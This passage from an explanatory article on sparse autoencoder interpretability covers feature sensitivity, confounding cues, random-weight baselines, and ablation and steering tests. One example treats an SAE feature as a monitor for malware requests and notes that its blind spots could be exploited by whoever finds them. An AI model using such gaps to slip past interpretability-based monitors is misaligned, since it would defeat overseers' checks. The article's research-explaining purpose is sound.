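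These averages look much better than Anthropic's results, but the two tests measure different things. If the brain sciences feature responds only to a particular kind of writing about neuroscience, new texts that imitate its examples will usually activate it, while a random passage about nerve fibres may not. Tian and colleagues found slight evidence of this in early trials, where adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

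Their sample also favours easy features. It leaves out features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens or often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text to about 21 tokens. For the widest SAEs, these rules removed 79% of features. Rare features and those that depend on a long context could have much lower sensitivity.

### Why a clean plot can belong to a poor detector

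Suppose a company uses a feature to detect requests for malware, and 100 out of a million messages contain such a request. The feature fires on 40% of these requests, and about 98% of its alerts are correct. It therefore fires on about 41 messages, 40 of them correctly. A reviewer who reads only the alerts will think the feature works well, because the 60 requests it missed aren't among them.

A lack of alerts is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Requests for malware make up 100 in a million of all messages, and still about 60 in a million of the messages without an alert.

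Lowering the alert threshold wouldn't catch the missed requests, because their activation is exactly zero. If absorption is the cause, the feature is off for a type of malware because that type has its own feature. The feature will probably miss that type repeatedly, and anyone who discovers the gap can exploit it.

Combining features can raise sensitivity. If a second feature fired on 250 of the 400 chess terms that the main one misses, the pair would have a sensitivity of 85%. But someone has to find the second feature, and its off-concept firings would add to those of the first. If labelled examples are available, a linear probe may be the better detector. None of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B had first-letter features that performed as well as the probes.

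## Does a clean plot show that the model uses the concept?

A clean plot shows only that a feature's activations coincide with a concept in one corpus, not that the model uses the concept. The feature may be responding to a cue that usually accompanies the concept, or the SAE may have found a pattern in the text that even an untrained model would preserve in its activations. A model can also represent a concept without using it. The histogram would look the same in all of these cases, so telling them apart takes experiments.

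### Cues that accompany the concept

Many of the images that most strongly activate 3b:379, the curve detector discussed earlier, show clocks. Someone who saw only those images could reasonably call it a clock detector. The researchers ruled this out with attribution. The neuron's total is a weighted sum of activations in the layer below, so each lower neuron contributes its activation times its weight. The researchers visualized these contributions for each photograph and found that the neuron was responding to the curves. It also fires on plain drawn curves, which have no dial or hands.

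Text has the same problem. Suppose most of the chess terms in a corpus come from game reports with move notation, such as "Nf3". A feature that responds to words near this kind of notation would have almost the same plot as a feature for chess. The two labels make different predictions only for unusual texts:

| Text | If the feature responds to chess | If it responds to notation |
|---|---|---|
| a game report with notation | on | on |
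| a chess scene in a novel, without notation | on | off |
| a knitting pattern with "K2, P2" | off | on |
| a soup recipe | off | off |

Nearly all texts in the corpus match the first or last row, so a larger sample may not help much. It's easier to write texts for the two middle rows than to find them.

Templeton and colleagues did this for feature 1M/1013764, the "errors in code" feature from the discussion of weak activations. The misspelling "rihgt" activates it in code but not in English prose, so the misspelling alone can't explain the activation. They also found that the feature activates on corpus texts containing array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, and false assertions such as 1==2, none of which requires a typo.

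Another of their features, 1M/697189, passes a harder test. It fires on the function name "bar" when bar adds two numbers but not when it multiplies them. It also fires when bar only calls another function that does the adding. The definition of bar then has no plus sign, so the feature can't just be responding to one there.

Tests like these can only rule out cues that somebody thought of. They also use a few hand-written examples, so they show what a feature can distinguish but not how often it does so in ordinary text.

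### Clean plots from models with random weights

An SAE's features depend on the text as well as the model. Even in a model with random weights, the token "file" always starts as the same vector and the layers transform it in the same way, so its vectors tend to stay close together. An SAE can give them a feature of their own. A plot of that feature, coloured by whether the token is "file", could be perfectly clean even though the model has learned nothing.

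The same can happen with any pattern that is already in the input. Suppose the input vector is a sum of a few active directions:

x = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …

A layer that only multiplies by a weight matrix W turns this into

Wx = z₁·(Wd₁) + z₂·(Wd₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the amounts z₁, z₂ and so on haven't. If an SAE recovered these amounts exactly, its histograms would be the same before and after the layer, even if W were random. Real layers are more complicated, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain how random networks could preserve such structure. In the paper's small-scale experiments, passing data through a random network sometimes made the data look even sparser.

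Bricken and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and training an SAE on the result. Many of the new features fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations of these that made much sense.

The scrambled model's features nevertheless had a higher median score in the automated test described earlier, in which Claude predicts activations from an explanation. Single-token features are easy to explain and predict. Bricken and colleagues classed a feature as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its top interval. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the scrambled model's scored about as well as polysemantic neurons. Human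 ratings also favoured the trained model, partly because sensible output tokens counted towards the rating.

Heap and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with models from the Pythia family that had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Trained | nothing |
| Re-randomised | random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance in each matrix |
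| Re-randomised except embeddings | as above, but the input and output token weights stay as trained |
| Step 0 | the weights are those from before training began |
| Noise control | the weights are trained, but each token gets a new random input vector every time it appears |

For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features and used them to judge whether marked tokens activated each feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The control suggests that consistent input vectors matter, because without them the SAE found little even in a trained model. The random versions of the smallest models had lower scores, so the problem seems to get worse with size.

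The 2023 human ratings distinguished trained from random one-layer models effectively, as did the scores for features that weren't tied to one token. But the median automated score was higher for the random models, so Heap and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the 2023 scores distinguished the two effectively.

They also found a difference between the trained and random models that the scores missed. For each feature, they added up the activation on each distinct token in its top texts and calculated the entropy of these totals. A feature that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower, and the features didn't become more complex with depth.

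High entropy isn't enough by itself, since the noise control had consistently high entropy and nearly useless explanations. But a reader can apply a rough version of the test to any plot by counting the distinct tokens the feature fires on in the sample texts. If a "chess" feature fires only on "bishop", its plot is evidence only of a "bishop" detector. The evidence is stronger for the Arabic feature, which fires on many different tokens that would have no particular reason to share a direction in a model with random weights.

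Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores of this kind can't establish that SAEs find something extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra. They also cite earlier work on chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the way most language concepts are, which would leave less structure already in the input for random weights to preserve.

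Several studies from 2026 look for measures that do distinguish trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high explanation scores for a random GPT-2, but that model's features didn't recur when the researchers trained new SAEs from different random starting points. This is slightly surprising because a feature for a single token should be easy to find again. Some features of trained models are unstable too, so a feature that doesn't recur isn't necessarily meaningless.

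*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs for a trained and a random copy of SmolLM2-135M without using any activating texts. It measures, roughly, how evenly the SAEs' directions share the available space. The random copy stayed close to the measure's floor, and the trained one exceeded it in all ten layers tested. The result comes from one pair of models.

Trained and random models differ more clearly when the search uses raw dimensions of the model instead of SAE features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran the same feature search on trained and random versions of three models, scoring 175 candidates by how well they separated a concept from other text. None reached the cutoff of 0.75 in the random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in the random Mistral 7B. A separate search without labels found one possible feature in 600 attempts, and its tokens, which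 included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo", had nothing obvious in common. So not every method finds convincing features in a model with random weights. An SAE may be more likely to find them because it trains directly on the vectors and has room for thousands of individual tokens.

### Random parts inside the SAE

A different control keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with the feature directions fixed at random values, the feature directions kept close to random starting values, or the encoder weights fixed at random values. The table shows some of their results for Gemma. The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs and the others are for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens.

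| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder weights random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of explanations | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The "near random" constraint still leaves plenty of room for learning, so the second column of results is less alarming than it looks. These directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at a right angle to its start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

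The last column is the most relevant to activation plots because the encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and the other two restricted versions could still learn the encoder. With random encoder weights, the SAE could learn only each feature's threshold and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. About 30% of the features still had explanations with an accuracy above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. That is far below the fully trained average, but enough to produce many convincing examples. The result also fits the BERT study, in which most random directions had a pattern in their top sentences.

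Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variation but closely matched only three of the directions, while a TopK SAE matched 99.9% of them. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, TopK matched 43% and the other three types of SAE matched only 7–9%, mostly the most common directions. An SAE can therefore rebuild vectors fairly well from directions other than the ones that produced them. Unlike real concepts, the artificial directions were active independently of each other, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as criticism of the usual tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

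### Does the feature affect the output?

Even a feature that depends on the model's training might play no part in its predictions. The SAE is trained only on activation vectors, without information about how later parts of the model use them. If a feature fires on Arabic script and also makes the model more likely to produce Arabic script, the SAE's training didn't guarantee that match. Testing how a feature affects the model's output is therefore a useful check on the plot.

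Checking the **logit weights** is the test that takes the least compute. In a one-layer model, multiplying a feature's direction by the weights that come after it gives, for each token in the vocabulary, approximately how much each unit of activation adds to that token's logit. For the Arabic feature, most of these numbers are near zero, and a small separate group on the right belongs to Arabic characters and tokens that form parts of them.

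Bricken and colleagues also asked Claude to predict, from a feature's explanation, which tokens the feature would promote. Median accuracy was 0.74 for features of the trained model, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.5, the same as guessing, for features of the scrambled model. The trained model's features therefore scored higher on this test, whereas the scrambled model's had the higher median score when Claude predicted activations.

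Logit weights can overstate an effect, though. If each unit of the chess feature's activation adds 0.02 to the logit of "pawn", an activation of 6 raises a probability of 1% only to 1.13%. If each unit adds 0.5, the same activation raises the probability to about 17%. A list of promoted tokens could put "pawn" first in both cases. The feature might also fire only where other features make those tokens extremely unlikely, or the approximation of the model's normalisation step might be poor. In a deeper model, a feature can also act through later layers, which a direct multiplication leaves out.

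**Ablation** removes the feature to measure its effect on real text. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature in one short passage, the model got worse at predicting every token in Arabic script but better at predicting a full stop. The feature had been making punctuation shared with other scripts less likely.

Ablation also shows that a strong activation isn't always important. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and compared "sad" with "happy" as the next word. The two features with the largest effects were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. The three features with the highest average activation, excluding those for the start of the text, were for wanting to be alone, "be" in phrases such as "want to be", and the word "alone". The last two may well have clean plots, but they explain much less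 about why the model chose "sad".

A small ablation effect is harder to interpret because other features for Arabic script may still supply enough information when the main one is removed. Researchers can test for this by removing related features together. An ablation result also applies only to the texts and outputs that the researchers measured.

**Steering** sets a feature to a chosen value, often where it would normally be off. Templeton and colleagues tried this with several features of Claude 3 Sonnet:

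| Feature | Value, relative to its maximum | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times | described itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 times | mentioned a bridge when it otherwise wouldn't |
| Errors in code | 3 times | invented an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 times | gave the output that the faulty code would have had without the bug |
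| Addition | 5 times | gave 3 as the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2 |

The code results are especially informative because they can be compared with a right answer. The model treated the program as if it contained errors or addition, rather than just talking about them more. With a slightly different prompt, the negative setting made the model rewrite the faulty code correctly, although Templeton and colleagues say this depended on the details of the prompt.

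However, these values are far outside the feature's normal range. A ReLU feature can't be negative, so no text could produce the −5 setting. Steering at ten times the maximum shows what the direction can do to the model, but not what an ordinary activation does. Bricken and colleagues stayed within the observed range when they set the Arabic feature to its maximum after the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and they report that the generated text matched the feature's interpretation. Repeating this test at several ordinary strengths, and with random directions of the same length for comparison, would give better evidence of normal use.

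The plot and steering also test different things. The plot depends on the encoder weights, which determine when the feature fires, while steering adds the feature's direction. In Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, the encoder weights and the direction had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5. Steering could therefore have the expected effect even if the encoder often fires on the wrong texts, or the reverse.

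Effects that involve many features at once are weaker evidence about any one of them. For example, one goal of the causal editing test in Korznikov and colleagues' table is to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. A trained mask selects which feature values to replace with those from "Tokyo". With tens of thousands of features to choose from, training can produce a mask that selects a useful combination even when the individual directions are random. Changing one already labelled feature, without fitting anything to the result, is a stricter test of that label.

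Ablation can also help explain a plot's off-concept firings. If removing the chess feature makes predictions worse on its 200 off-concept firings, the model is using at least some of them, and the label probably needs to be broader. If predictions stay the same or improve, the firings are more likely to be noise. For example, ablation confirmed that the DNA feature's firing on punctuation, described earlier, was useful to the model.
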